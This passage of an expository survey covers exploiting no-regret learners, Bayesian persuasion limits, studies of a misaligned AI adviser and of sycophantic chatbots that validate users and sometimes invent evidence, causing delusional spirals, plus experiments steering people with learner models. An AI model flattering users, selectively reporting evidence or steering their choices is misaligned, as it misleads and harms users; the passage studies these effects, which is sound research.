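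To find the limit of such exploitation, Deng and colleagues set up a control problem like Zhu's. The learner's state is the total past payoff for each of its actions. The optimizer's moves change these totals, and the learner plays the action with the largest one. They proved that the solution gives the most a non-adaptive optimizer can guarantee per round against all mean-based learners, but left open how to compute it. They conjecture that the best plan either has at most as many stages as the learner has actions, or repeats a cycle of that many stages. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains that an optimizer may profit by deliberately taking the learner through states it would never reach under a repeated fixed commitment.

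### Why low swap regret caps the optimizer

Swap regret, a stricter measure of the learner's performance, is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each of its actions with the best single substitute in all the rounds where it played that action. In the three-action example, the learner played Right in 450 rounds, and Mid would have earned it 1 in each of them. Its swap regret is therefore 450, although its ordinary regret is zero.

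Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's average swap regret falls to zero, no optimizer can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. This holds even for an adaptive optimizer that knows the learner's algorithm.

To see why, we can group the rounds by what the learner played. In the rounds where it played Right, the optimizer played some mix of rows. If another action would have done much better against that mix, the learner would have high swap regret. With low swap regret, Right must therefore be nearly a best response to the mix. The optimizer's average payoff in those rounds is then about what it would have earned by committing to the mix and having the learner respond with Right. By definition, no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to the rounds where the learner played Left or Mid, so the optimizer's average payoff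 over all rounds can exceed the Stackelberg value only slightly, because the learner's actions are only nearly best responses.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that if the learner's swap regret averages r per round, the optimizer earns at most the Stackelberg value plus Cr per round, where C is a constant that depends on the game. In the two-column game above, the Stackelberg value and C are both 1.5, so the optimizer earns at most 1.5015 per round against a learner with an average swap regret of 0.001.

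A learner can achieve low swap regret by running a separate copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each of its actions. The copy for Right tracks the rounds in which the learner plays Right and learns which actions would have been better in those rounds. In every round, the learner combines the copies' recommendations into one set of probabilities over its actions. With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a million rounds, Hartline's bound on the average swap regret of such a method is about 0.004.

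This learner escapes the trap in the three-action game. When it moves from Left to Right, the copy for Right has an almost empty record, so the 500 rounds of Top don't count against Mid. The first few rounds of Bottom are enough to make Mid look better, and the optimizer starts losing 2 per round.

If the learner has only two actions, any no-regret algorithm gives the same protection. The only swaps are to replace the first action with the second, the second with the first, or both at once. Each one-way swap is the same as playing a single action throughout, which ordinary regret already covers. The gain from swapping both is the sum of the other two gains. So in the two-column game, no optimizer can beat 1.5 in the long run against a no-regret learner.

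Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved a converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If a learning algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more in total than the Stackelberg value. In that game, the optimizer's payoff is half of what the learner would have gained by making the best swap. A learner that best-responds never gains from a swap, so the Stackelberg value is at most 0, but this learner would have gained R over the whole sequence, so the optimizer earns R/2. A learner is therefore protected in every game if and only if its swap regret is low. A learner with high swap regret may still be safe in a particular game.

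### Contracts and persuasion

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, extended these results to a broad class of economic problems in which one party, the principal, tries to influence another, the agent. They write U* for the principal's Stackelberg value, Reg(T) for the agent's total regret and SReg(T) for its total swap regret. The principal can secure an average of at least

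U* − O(√(Reg(T)/T))

and against an agent with low swap regret it cannot earn more than

U* + O(SReg(T)/T)

O(…) omits constant factors. The principal can secure the lower amount with one fixed strategy, without knowing the agent's algorithm. It cannot exceed the upper limit even if it knows the algorithm and keeps changing its strategy.

Because of the square root, the lower amount approaches U* much more slowly as regret falls. In the two-column game, an average regret of 0.001 guarantees the optimizer about 1.42, which is 0.08 below the Stackelberg value, while the same amount of swap regret lets it exceed that value by at most 0.0015. Dividing the regret by 100 divides the shortfall by only about 10. The optimizer has to keep a safety margin, and with a smaller margin the learner loses less from each mistake, so the same regret allows more mistakes. Lin and Chen show that in some problems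 no strategy lets the principal avoid this loss.

In a contract problem, the principal offers pay that depends on results, and the agent decides how hard to work. Suppose a project is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds. Working costs the agent 0.2 and raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%. The smallest bonus for success that makes working worthwhile is 0.4, which leaves the principal an average of 0.48. Against an agent with low swap regret, the principal can't beat 0.48 per round in the long run by paying large bonuses at first and cutting them once the agent is used to working.

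In Bayesian persuasion, the principal is the sender and the agent is the receiver. The usual theory assumes that the sender commits to a rule for what it will reveal, and that the receiver knows this rule. In Lin and Chen's model, the receiver knows neither the rule nor the prior probabilities. It learns from experience how to respond to each message, so a sender that keeps using the same rule can still secure close to U*. Low swap regret caps the sender at U* as before, provided the receiver also has low swap regret within the rounds that share a message. The proof sorts the rounds by message and action together. Mean-based receivers remain exploitable, and Lin and Chen give a problem in which a sender does significantly better than U* against one.

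### When the cap is slow to take effect

The constant C can be very large, as Hartline shows with another game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.001 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the optimizer ever plays Up, the learner's best response is Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But if the learner mistakenly chooses Left, it loses at most 0.001 and the optimizer can earn 1. Here C is 1,000, so an average swap regret of 0.0005, which would be harmless in most games, allows the optimizer to earn as much as 0.5 per round. To limit the optimizer to 0.01 per round, the learner must reduce its average swap regret to 0.00001. If the learner's algorithm is set for payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline's general bound guarantees this only after about 55 billion rounds. The cap is therefore weakest when the learner has little at stake and the optimizer has a lot.

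The benchmark can also change when the learner has limited resources. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) gives an algorithm for a learner whose total spending must stay within a budget. Against this learner, an adaptive optimizer can gain at most order √T in total over a budgeted version of the Stackelberg value. The optimizer can secure that value, apart from differences in how ties are broken, by playing at most two fixed strategies, one after the other.

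### Learners with private information

The cap needs a stronger condition if the learner has information about its own payoffs that the optimizer lacks. Game theorists call this a Bayesian game. One example is a repeated auction where a bidder's value for the item changes from round to round and only the bidder knows it. If the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best fixed price is 0.5, which sells half the time and earns the seller an average of 0.25 per round. The item is worth 0.5 to the bidder on average. In 2018, Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg showed that a seller can collect almost all of that 0.5 from a mean-based bidder by changing the auction over time.

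Mansour and colleagues showed that an optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round even if the bidder defends itself by running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each value it might have. The earlier proof fails here because it requires a single commitment that accounts for everything the learner does in a group of rounds. A high-value bidder and a low-value bidder may change their bids at different times. Each may then be responding well to the seller's average play over a different set of rounds, and there may be no single commitment that produces both responses.

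Mansour and colleagues proposed a stronger form of swap regret that is sufficient for protection and a weaker one that is necessary, and showed that the two differ. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, which is that the learner has low "profile swap regret". The condition also covers extensive-form games, such as poker and bargaining, in which players make several moves in sequence. To calculate profile swap regret, one averages the joint play over all rounds and splits that average into pieces, each consisting of one strategy for the optimizer and one for the learner. Profile swap regret is the total the learner would gain by best-responding within each piece, using the split that makes this total smallest.

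Efficient algorithms can keep profile swap regret to order √T. However, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also proved that calculating this regret from a record of play is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games. A designer can thus build a learner with a guarantee against manipulation, but an auditor who has only the record may have no practical way to measure the learner's regret.

### Several learners at once

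When there is more than one learner, low swap regret for each no longer protects them as a group. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two learners. In each round, the optimizer and both learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 for matching the optimizer, and the optimizer earns 1 if the learners disagree with each other. Both learners run the same low-swap-regret algorithm but randomize independently.

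If the optimizer alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, neither number gets ahead by more than one round, so both learners stay very close to 50–50 and disagree about half the time. Even if the optimizer uses the fixed strategy of flipping a fair coin each round, one number will get ahead by chance, and both learners will then lean towards it and agree more often. Alternating therefore earns more per round than any fixed strategy could, and the gap doesn't shrink as T grows. Collina and colleagues prove a gap of only about 0.00001 per round, because they needed only to show that it stays above zero.

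The learners can prevent this by coordinating. Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that keep each learner's swap regret low and leave the optimizer no long-run advantage over its best fixed strategy. In each round, the learners must calculate a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. No known algorithm does this quickly for every large game. Collina and colleagues proved that the difficulty is unavoidable, since any fast way for independent learners to get this joint protection along with low ordinary regret would also give a fast way to calculate Nash equilibria. Learners that shared secret random numbers could avoid the problem by acting as a single learner, but competing sellers may not trust each other enough to do so, and regulators often restrict what they may share.

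The optimizer can also do worse when it faces several learners. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that it is then no longer guaranteed its Stackelberg value. In the simplest example, two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two conventions, and the optimizer earns 0 under the first convention and 1 under the second. If the learners start with the first, they have no reason to leave it, and the optimizer gets 0 forever although its Stackelberg value is 1. In another example, every Nash equilibrium between the learners gives the optimizer 0, but two low-regret learners fall into a three-round cycle that gives it an average of −1/3. The optimizer can still secure a lower benchmark, which D'Andrea calls the correlated Stackelberg value. This benchmark assumes that the learners settle into the pattern that is worst for the optimizer among those in which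 neither learner could gain by swapping one action for another.

### When the optimizer does not know the learner's payoffs

Ma and Zhou's reward-poisoning optimizer could steer a learner knowing only that its regret was low, because the optimizer set the learner's rewards. In a repeated game, an optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can't predict its best responses. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that knowing the learner has low regret is then not enough to steer it. The proof constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For every strategy the optimizer might use, some no-regret learner keeps it below the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. The optimizer could come close to that value in either game if it knew which one it was playing, but a low-regret learner need not reveal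 its payoffs.

Knowing something about the update rule can remove this obstacle. Suppose the learner has two actions, and after each round it shifts its probabilities towards whichever action would have done better against the optimizer's last strategy. An optimizer that can see those probabilities can try a strategy and learn from the direction of the shift which action is the best response. If the optimizer also has two actions, it can find the tipping point by repeated halving. In the two-column game the tipping point is at 50%, and ten trials narrow it down to a range of about 0.1 percentage points. The optimizer then commits to a strategy slightly on the safe side of it.

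Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar also study learners that have any number of actions and use mirror ascent, a family of update rules that includes multiplicative weights. The optimizer knows the rule and its step sizes, but the updates may contain random noise, which the learner may add on purpose to hide its payoffs. The optimizer plays each of its actions many times, infers the learner's payoffs from the changes in the learner's probabilities, and averages out the noise. It doesn't need the exact payoffs, because multiplying them all by a positive number, or adding the same amount to the payoffs of all the learner's actions against a given optimizer action, doesn't change the learner's best responses.

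If the learner's regret grows like √T, an optimizer that already knows the learner's payoffs can keep its total shortfall from the Stackelberg value to order T^0.75. Estimating the payoffs first adds a smaller loss, of order T^0.67. Over a long game, an optimizer that knows how this learner updates therefore loses little by having to estimate its payoffs.

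## Theorems and simulations on moving a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs

Lin and Chen's benchmark for persuasion is how well a sender could do with a receiver who knows the sender's rule and reasons correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed how to calculate this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their model, the sender and receiver have the same prior probabilities for the states of the world. The sender commits to a rule that sets the probability of each message in each state. The receiver sees the message, updates their beliefs and chooses an action. The sender may choose a vague rule or a precise one, but cannot change or hide the message afterwards.

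Their main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. With no evidence the judge always acquits, and with a perfect investigation the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it reports 60 as guilty, and 30 of those are innocent. The judge knows this, considers each of the 60 equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and convicts them all.

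### Beliefs must average to the prior

No investigation can raise the conviction rate above 60%. To see why, take any claim and any rule for sending messages. The probability of a message, multiplied by the receiver's belief after seeing it, is the probability that the message appears and the claim is true. Adding this up over all the messages gives the total probability that the claim is true:

sum of P(message) × P(claim | message) = P(claim)

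The receiver's possible beliefs after the message must therefore average to the prior. In the example, the judge assigns guilt a probability of 50% in 60% of cases and 0% in the rest, which averages to 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved the converse, that some rule produces any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior, so correct reasoning places no other limit on the sender.

The limit on how often a belief can reach a given level follows directly. Suppose a belief with prior p reaches level t or higher with probability q. Those cases contribute at least q × t to the average, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero, so q × t is at most p:

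q ≤ p/t

For the judge, the limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A belief that starts at 10% can reach 90% at most one time in nine. The sender can achieve that rate by sending a favourable message every time the claim is true and one time in 81 when it is false. The other eight times in nine, the receiver learns that the claim is false.

The bound covers a whole conversation as well as a single message. If a sender could bring the belief to 90% at some point in more than one conversation in nine, it could stop talking whenever the belief reached 90%. That plan would be a rule for sending messages that breaks the bound.

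There is a stricter limit on false beliefs. When a well-informed Bayesian is 99% sure of something, it is wrong at most 1% of the time. If the claim is false, its belief reaches t with probability at most

p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p))

With a prior of 50% and a level of 99%, this is 1 in 99, or about 1%.

Since the average belief cannot move, a sender whose payoff is proportional to the receiver's belief gains nothing from persuasion. The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when the belief in guilt reaches 50%. Raising the belief to that level for some defendants wins convictions, and lowering it to zero for others loses none, because the judge would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

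Commitment is realistic in some settings, such as clinical trials that researchers must register in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender who can't commit never gains more than one who can, provided the receiver understands the situation, so their results are upper bounds for both. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022) studies a sender who commissions a report and can influence it with a probability the receiver knows. If the prosecutor can replace the report with "guilty" with a probability of up to 3/7, a more accurate investigation still yields a 60% conviction rate. Above 3/7, even with a perfect investigation, a defendant reported "guilty" is less than 50% likely to be guilty, so the conviction rate drops to zero.

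### Receivers with the wrong rule or the wrong prior

The averaging limit assumes that the receiver knows the sender's rule, shares an accurate prior with the sender, and updates by Bayes' rule. The Bayesian learners that Zhu taught with chosen examples did not meet the first condition, because they treated the examples as random draws. Nor does the reader in the earlier restaurant example, if the owner shows only favourable reviews and the reader takes them for a random sample. Five such reviews raise the reader's belief from 30% to 93%. The p/t bound would allow a rise to 90% at most a third of the time, but the owner can achieve it whenever there are five favourable reviews to show. A reader who knew that the owner would find five such reviews for any restaurant would learn nothing from them.

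*Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) drops the assumption that the sender and receiver share a prior. If the receiver gives a claim a 10% chance but the true chance is 50%, the receiver needs a message 81 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to reach 90%. The receiver expects to see such a message at most one time in nine, but the sender can deliver it about 51% of the time. If the true chance were 1%, the sender could deliver it only 2.2% of the time. The p/t bound is therefore reliable only if p is accurate, and someone who is too sceptical of a claim is easier to persuade than the bound suggests.

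### Receivers who do not follow Bayes' rule

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) studies receivers who make systematic errors. For a large class of such errors, the receiver's belief after a message depends only on the prior and on the belief a correct reasoner would have reached. The correct beliefs must still average to the prior. The sender can therefore work out which correct belief would produce the desired mistaken one, and apply the averaging limit to that correct belief.

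A conservative receiver moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct belief. If the judge moves 80% of the way, the correct belief after the report must be 55% for the judge to reach 50%, so the conviction rate is at most 0.3/0.55, about 55%. A receiver with base-rate neglect gives the prior too little weight. If the judge uses the square root of the prior odds, an uninformative report raises the judge's belief from 30% to 40%, and the prosecutor can obtain convictions in 76% of cases.

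Correlation neglect, which means treating several copies of the same message as independent evidence, has a much larger effect. If a message is 1.55 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, a receiver who makes this error multiplies the odds of the claim by 81 after seeing ten copies. The sender can use such a weak message often, in 64% of the cases where the claim is false.

| Receiver | Highest conviction rate, from a prior of 30% | Highest chance of moving a belief from 10% to 90% |
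|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 60% | 11% |
| Moves 80% of the way to the correct belief | 55% | 0% |
| Uses the square root of the prior odds | 76% | 13% |
| Treats ten copies of a message as independent | 94% | 68% |

With a hundred copies, the last figure rises to 96%. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin proved that with enough messages, a sender can get as close as it likes to its best possible payoff against a receiver with correlation neglect. The averaging limit therefore gives such a receiver almost no protection.

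The zero in the table applies to a single message. A conservative receiver who starts at 10% and sees conclusive proof moves only to 82%, but a second conclusive message raises the belief to 96%. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) proves that senders do better with several messages than with one for a class of receivers that includes conservative ones. The proof assumes that the receiver eventually reaches the correct belief if the same information keeps arriving.

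Errors in reasoning do not always help the sender. De Clippel and Zhang point out that the worst receiver for a sender is one who never updates, and the best is one who believes whatever the message states. More conservatism always makes persuasion harder when the sender cares only about the receiver's action, but it can help a sender who also cares about the facts. In one example, an employee investigates a new venture for his manager. He wants to run the venture if it is promising, but the manager will give it to a colleague if she becomes more than 80% confident, so he must keep his reports vague. If the manager is slightly conservative, the employee can report more accurately without losing the job, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.3.

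De Clippel and Zhang proved that no two different error rules of the usual kind, including Bayes' rule, rank in the same order in every persuasion problem. A bias can protect the receiver. For example, a customer who is too sceptical of a product may buy it only when the seller's recommendation is very informative, and so make better purchases than a perfectly rational customer would.

The sender also needs to know which errors the receiver makes. If the prosecutor thinks the judge's belief may be off by up to 5 percentage points, the safe choice is an investigation that justifies a belief of 55%. This lowers the conviction rate from 60% to about 55%, so a small uncertainty about the receiver does this sender little harm.

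### How much a misaligned adviser leaves the receiver

The prosecutor's investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. A judge who always acquits is right 70% of the time. With the investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 defendants out of 100 and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70%.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much better the receiver can do when there are many facts to learn. Their sender is an AI system that knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions. The human receiver wants to get as many answers right as possible, while the AI wants the receiver to answer yes as often as possible. R₀ is the number of answers the receiver would expect to get right from the prior alone, and R is the number it gets right when the AI uses the rule that is best for itself. They proved that

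R ≤ (n + R₀)/2

The receiver can get at least half the answers right from the prior alone, so R is at most 3/2 of R₀.

The proof starts from a conflict of interest on questions whose true answer is no, where the receiver cannot both answer yes and be right. The more yes answers the AI obtains, the fewer correct answers are possible. Yachbes and Tardos then describe a rule that always obtains a good number of yes answers. The AI draws a second set of answers at random from the prior and shows the receiver both this set and the true one, without indicating which is which. Wherever at least one set has a yes, yes is at least as likely as no, so the receiver may as well answer yes. The AI's best rule obtains at least as many yes answers, which limits how many correct answers the receiver can have.

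In an example with six related questions, the receiver expects 3.1 correct answers from the prior alone and 3.9 under a rule that is best for the AI, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The best general bound on the ratio must therefore lie between 1.26 and 1.5. If the answers to the questions are independent, the receiver gains nothing.

The bound limits the receiver's benefit but does not limit harm. An honest adviser would tell the receiver all n answers. Since (n + R₀)/2 is halfway between R₀ and n, the theorem implies that the receiver misses at least half of the possible improvement when a misaligned AI uses its best rule. In the six-question example, the receiver gets at most 3.9 correct answers instead of 6.

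The model assumes that the receiver knows the AI's rule and the prior. Such a receiver can always ignore the messages, and so can expect at least R₀ correct answers. A receiver who wrongly believes the AI is impartial has no such guarantee and may do worse than with no adviser.

### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a receiver of this kind in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users, and delusional spiralling is their term for a user's growing confidence in a false belief over a long conversation. The chatbot in their model chooses replies only to validate whatever the user has just expressed, and has no target belief.

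The user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and gives each a 50% chance. In fact they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, choosing "dangerous" with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence. Each one independently supports the truth with probability 60% and the false claim with probability 40%.
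3. The chatbot tells the user about one of them. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing the message that most strengthens the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule:

new P(H) ∝ P′(message | H) × old P(H)

H is either of the two possibilities, and P′ is the user's model of how the chatbot chooses its messages. Chandra and colleagues' naive user assumes every reply is impartial. For this user, each message that supports "dangerous" multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each message that supports "safe" divides them by 1.5. The user becomes at least 99% sure of the false claim once the messages supporting it outnumber those opposing it by 12. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

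If b is the user's current belief in the false claim, the next message supports that claim with probability

0.4(1 − π) + πb

With π at 50%, this is 45% for an undecided user and 65% for one who is already 90% sure. The tipping point is a belief of 60%. Above it, the false belief tends to grow, because the user states it and the chatbot confirms it more often. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a more elaborate model, in which a user's opinion can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional.

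Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π from 0 to 1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common at π = 10%, and occurred in half of the conversations at π = 100%. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer at every value of π above zero. Invented evidence therefore explains only part of the effect, and the rest comes from the chatbot responding to the user's opinion.

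### Restricting the chatbot to true statements

Chandra and colleagues then prevented the chatbot from making up evidence. When it replies sycophantically, it can still choose whichever of its two true pieces of evidence better suits the user's opinion. At least one of the two supports the false claim 64% of the time, so a fully sycophantic chatbot can usually give a user who believes that claim true evidence for it.

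The model's settings are simple enough that one can calculate how often a naive user would become 99% sure of the false claim in a conversation of unlimited length. The simulations stop after 100 rounds, which can only lower these rates.

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
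| 50% | 31% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

Restricting the chatbot to true statements helps a great deal, but a fully sycophantic one would still mislead about one naive user in seven. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the restriction also reduced spirals without eliminating them, and even at π = 10% they were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found sycophancy rates of roughly 50% to 70% in leading models, but these rates may not apply to their simulated chatbot, whose sycophantic replies are always as persuasive as possible.

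The exact percentages depend on the settings, which Chandra and colleagues chose arbitrarily. For example, they report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers all the rates but leaves the comparisons between chatbots the same.

### Warning the user

An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often, a rate written as π. The user starts by considering every value of π equally likely, then updates beliefs about π and vaccine safety together. If the replies agree with the user's opinions suspiciously often, the user gives the replies less weight.

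This made catastrophic spirals much rarer at every value of π. With a chatbot that could invent evidence, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot only when π was between 10% and 50%. The rate declined from 60% upwards because the user quickly noticed the flattery and stopped learning from the replies. Such a user tends to remain undecided, and so avoids a false belief but doesn't learn the truth.

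Informed users spiraled more often when the chatbot was restricted to true statements than when it could invent evidence. The rate of spirals rose with π and was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when π was 20% or more. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected facts leave fewer statistical traces than invented ones, so the user finds it harder to detect the sycophancy. The rate was still lower than for naive users with the same chatbot.

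### Why the spirals do not break the averaging limit

A rate of 50% is possible because the naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly to a false assumption, that the chatbot picks its evidence at random. A Bayesian who had a prior of 50% and knew how the chatbot picks its evidence would reach 99% certainty in a false claim at most 1% of the time.

Even for naive users, the average belief does not move when averaged over both possible truths. The two claims are symmetric in the model, so a fully sycophantic chatbot makes half of its users certain that vaccines are dangerous and half certain that they are safe, whichever is true, and their beliefs still average to 50%. But their certainty is not a reliable guide to the truth, because users who are 99% sure are right only half the time.

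A chatbot with a target could also move users' average belief. If it sent only messages that supported "dangerous", every naive user would be 99% sure of that claim after 12 messages. By the p/t bound, a user who knew how it chose its messages would become that sure at most 50.5% of the time. Chandra and colleagues' figures therefore show what a chatbot can do by accident, and one with a target could have a much larger effect on the same user.

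The informed user starts the conversation with a correct model of the chatbot, except that π is unknown. The limit on false beliefs therefore applies to the average over all values of π, so the average rate of catastrophic spirals cannot exceed about 1%. The rate can be higher at some values of π if it is lower at others. The user's uncertainty about π makes it easier for a moderately sycophantic chatbot to mislead them, because its replies look much like those of a more honest one.

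De Clippel and Zhang's results show that an ideal user's robustness is not always an upper bound on a real person's, although Chandra and colleagues describe it as one. A person who updates more slowly than Bayes' rule requires would need more than 12 one-sided messages to become 99% sure, and a person who never updates cannot spiral. The simulations show that correct updating is not enough to protect someone who trusts a sycophantic source, but not that real people are at least as vulnerable as ideal users.

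Two studies provide some evidence that the mechanism operates outside the model. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses real conversations that involved delusions. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and the users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which the chatbot and the user influenced each other fitted these conversations significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user. A better fit does not prove that the chatbots caused the beliefs, and the sample consisted of conversations that had already gone wrong.

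*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 504 people tried to discover a hidden rule. Of those who saw random examples, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who used a standard GPT chatbot. The rate was 8.4% with a chatbot that gave confirming examples and 14.1% with one that gave disconfirming examples, a difference that was not statistically significant. The theory predicts this large gap between random and chatbot-selected evidence if people treat selected examples as if they were random, but the discovery rates alone do not show how participants interpreted the examples.

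## Experiments that steer people with a model of how they learn

Most of the theorems assume that the optimizer has either the learner's update rule or a guarantee about the learner's performance. Nobody can look up a person's update rule, so to steer people, an optimizer has to estimate one from choices people have already made. The result is a learner model, a program that predicts someone's next choice from what they have chosen and received so far. The optimizer can test huge numbers of inputs on this model, keep the ones that work, and then use them on people.

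Experimenters have used models of how people learn to steer volunteers, mostly in simple games. They usually measure success by the target share, the percentage of trials on which a person picks the option the optimizer is steering them towards.

### A task with equal rewards

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes a task in which the optimizer controls only the timing of rewards. A participant chooses between two options 100 times, and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward but not whether the other option would have. Before each choice, the optimizer places a reward behind the target option, the other option, both or neither. It must place exactly 25 rewards behind each option over the session.

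Neither option is better overall, because each gives 25 rewards to someone who always picks it. Picking at random also earns 25 on average. The bandit theorems measure how much the optimizer has to change the rewards in total, but here the number of rewards is fixed and the optimizer can schedule them in advance in about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways.

One simple schedule relies on first impressions, putting all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end. Dan and Loewenstein tried this on a simulated Q-learner and got a target share of 55%. A fixed schedule that they optimized for Q-learning reached 64%, and an adaptive one reached 70%. A fixed schedule is just an adaptive schedule that doesn't respond to the learner's choices, so with an accurate model the best adaptive schedule is never worse than the best fixed one.

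Most of the gain disappeared when the model was inaccurate. Dan and Loewenstein also optimized schedules for CATIE, a different model of human choice, and tested them on the same Q-learner. The fixed schedule reached 53% and the adaptive one 52%, both below the simple plan.

### The choice engineering competition

These figures came from simulations. To find out what works on people, Dan and Loewenstein invited researchers to submit schedules to a competition, with separate tracks for fixed and adaptive ones. Entrants could use a mathematical model of choice or psychological principles. The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and tested each person on one schedule. Participants received 40 cents plus 1 cent for every reward they found.

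Two accounts of the competition published in 2025 appear to name different winners. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), which summarizes the organisers' findings, reports that the most effective schedule came from CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as following recent trends and repeating earlier choices. This schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their entry, which used no mathematical model of choice, beat every other algorithm in the competition.

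The two tracks probably explain the conflict. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues won with an adaptive entry, and they describe the organisers' 2023 preprint as an account of the fixed track. If the university's claim also concerns the fixed track, both statements can be true.

Even among fixed schedules, the lead over intuition seems to have been small. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the adaptive entry's designers recalls that the team's best fixed schedule, designed by intuition, reached about 64%, not significantly different from that track's winner. The schedule gave the target's rewards early. It delayed many of the other option's rewards until the end and placed others where participants had just won on the target, on the theory that people rarely switch straight after a win.

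### A schedule built on regularity

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues called their adaptive algorithm RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". When the designers tested fixed schedules on their own colleagues, those colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic, so RaCaS gives participants a pattern to find.

RaCaS rewards every second choice of the target in the first 11 trials, every third from trial 12, every fourth from trial 26, and every fifth from trial 41. It then returns to every fourth choice from trial 61 and every third from trial 81. The pattern stops if the participant tries the other option and resumes only after they return to the target. Ten unrewarded choices in a row trigger an easier version. RaCaS places the other option's rewards on trials when the target is also rewarded, because a participant who has understood the pattern has little reason to choose the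 other option then. It leaves any of these rewards that remain for the end of the session.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered two nearly identical versions, which reached target shares of 70.4% and 69.2%. On average, the 262 people who faced them chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than twice as often as the other option. The two versions outperformed the leading fixed schedule by 3 to 8 points and 2 to 7 points, respectively (95% confidence intervals). However, the reported effect size implies that participants varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 points.

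The designers conclude that regularity attracts people even when it brings no extra reward, but the experiment cannot distinguish this from ordinary reward learning. About three quarters of the rewards that participants found came from the target, which also yielded more reward per choice, so a learner driven only by reward would have favoured it too. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that a feeling of control or a dislike of risk could also explain the result. A clearer test would compare a regular schedule with an equally rewarding irregular one.

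The participants lost very little money by being steered. On average they earned about 25 rewards, as they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices most evenly, picking the target 40% to 60% of the time, earned 28, compared with 24.6 for everyone else, a difference worth about 3 cents. Always choosing either option would also have earned 25, so the participants had no regret on average. As in Ma and Zhou's attack, having no regret did not protect them from steering. Because so little money was at stake, the result is weak evidence of how people would respond if mistakes were expensive.

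### Training an optimizer on a copy of the learner

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, searched for the schedule by computer. They used the same task and worked in three steps.

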